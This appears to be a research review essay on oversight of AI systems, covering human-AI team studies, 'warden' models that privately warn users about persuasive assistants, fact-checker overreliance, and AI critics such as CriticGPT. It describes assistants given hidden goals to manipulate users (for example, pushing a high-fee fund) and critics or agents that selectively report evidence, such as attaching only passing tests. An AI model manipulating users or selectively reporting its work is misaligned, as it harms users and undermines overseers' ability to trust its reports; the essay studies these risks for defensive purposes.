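In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a chatbot answered hard questions better than either the people or the chatbot could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they talked to the chatbot for longer. Those who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. A repeat of the experiment showed a larger gap, 3.6 compared with 5.8.

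This pattern would appear if people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the chatbot's answer. Suppose a chatbot answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, including 20 of the 30 that a person knows. If the person answers those 30 and accepts the chatbot's answers to the rest, the team scores 80, even though the person never caught a mistake by examining the chatbot's reasoning. The advantage would disappear with a better chatbot that also answered all 30 correctly.

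The number of messages doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more errors. The pattern also didn't appear in the study's reading questions. Still, a team that outperforms its AI system may not be able to supervise a better one.

### A private warning during the conversation

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a second model can protect a person during a conversation with a persuasive one. This warden model reads the conversation and can send the person private notes, but it cannot block messages or see the other model's hidden reasoning.

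Each of 120 participants made four decisions with an AI assistant: whom to hire, which folders to share with a coding agent, which plan to pitch to a board, and where to invest. In two of the decisions, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. Half the participants also had an AI warden, which ran on an older and weaker model than the assistant.

Manipulative assistants succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios, but only 19 points in the hiring scenario, where it was not statistically significant.

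The warden also made people less willing to follow honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the investment task, it treated an honest assistant's case for the best fund as possible manipulation. Some of the drop did no harm, because people who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder often offered to share just the files it needed.

The good decisions that a warden spoils matter more when manipulation is rare. Per 100 conversations, the warden prevented 35 bad decisions when the assistant was manipulative and spoiled about nine good ones when it was honest. If both mistakes are equally harmful, a warden is worthwhile only when more than about one assistant in five is manipulative. If only one in 100 is, each successful manipulation would have to do about 24 times as much harm as a spoiled decision to justify a warden. These figures are rough because the estimate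 for honest assistants is imprecise and includes the harmless refusals.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models played the users. In the main simulation, a warden cut manipulative assistants' success from 34.7 to 12.3 percent and honest assistants' success by 14.8 points. After statistical adjustment, the warden raised the rate at which simulated users resisted manipulative assistants from 67.8 to 92.6 percent, and the rate at which they turned down honest ones from 7.0 to 17.7 percent. In signal detection terms, the warden helped simulated users tell the two kinds of assistant apart (sensitivity, d′, rose from about 1.9 to 2.4) but also made them more suspicious of both (the criterion, c, fell from about 0.5 to −0.3).

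Wachowiak and colleagues ran the same four scenarios with simulated and real users. The simulated users were harder to manipulate and, in every scenario except investment, followed the warden's advice against manipulative assistants much more closely. No single model predicted people's choices well, although averaging several models came closer. The researchers recommend using the simulation to compare warden designs, but not to estimate how easily people can be manipulated.

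Full explanations worked much better than bare warnings with simulated users. Manipulative assistants' success was 23 points lower when the warden could explain the danger. This result needs testing with people, who might not follow advice as readily as the simulated users did.

### Evidence without the explanation

Explanations have a worse record when people check facts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They tested it on sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker was more accurate than people overall, but people did better on the 280 sentences it was least confident about. For these sentences, they showed different groups of people different parts of its output.

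Unaided people were right 69.3 percent of the time. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right 73.3 percent of the time, the only significant improvement. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was wrong, this group did no worse than unaided people (64.0 compared with 61.5 percent).

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence were right 84 to 86 percent of the time when the verdict was right, compared with 79.3 percent for those who saw only the evidence. But when the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided people, which roughly canceled out the gains.

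Another group saw two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. This avoided the overreliance, but it also didn't help people when the fact-checker was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored both outputs.

After the raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and evidence no longer helped them with the difficult ones. Showing them the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. A company that tests an aid on new raters could therefore keep using it after it has begun to make them less accurate.

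In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people chose whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. They could open two source documents in the same window. Whether or not the system gave an explanation, participants most often named the documents as the most useful information, but they used the documents less when they had an explanation. People who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents.

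Easy access to source documents may affect how much people use them. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people clicked on an AI system's sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time. In their own early trials, some people read the documents and ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the task to make people consider its verdict. The final experiment may therefore understate how much people would rely on documents if they were free to ignore the AI system.

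### Whether judges need only pointers to evidence

A critique can also persuade people for the wrong reasons. CriticGPT invented bugs, the warden raised false alarms and the fact-checker gave mistaken explanations, though all were meant to help. Adding a third model to check the critic would give the judge one more output to assess.

One argument for AI critics is that the judge doesn't have to trust them if they point to something the judge can check. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote a program that was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir", but it only checked whether a file's location began with those characters. The critic, CriticGPT, objected that someone could get around this by giving another folder a similar name. A programmer can test the objection with a folder called "/safedir2", and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive CriticGPT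 is.

The experiments partly support this reply. Khan and colleagues' debates worked well with verified quotations, and quotations without a verdict helped Jain and colleagues' raters without misleading them. A user can confirm a warning that sharing a home folder would expose all their files, but can't check a warden's claim that an assistant's question "is designed to guide your response", because that claim is about motive.

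Pointers to evidence are less helpful when a critic chooses them selectively. A critic can use only genuine quotations and still leave out the one that matters, like an agent that attaches only its passing tests. In a debate, an opponent can supply what is missing, but only if it knows about it. The fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' study was trying to find the truth, so its success with selected quotations doesn't show what would happen with a model trying to mislead.

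By pointing to specific passages, a critic can also show that a fault exists more easily than it can show that there are none. If it reports no problems in 240 proofs, it has no passage to quote, and the judge still has to find out how many of the proofs the critic read.
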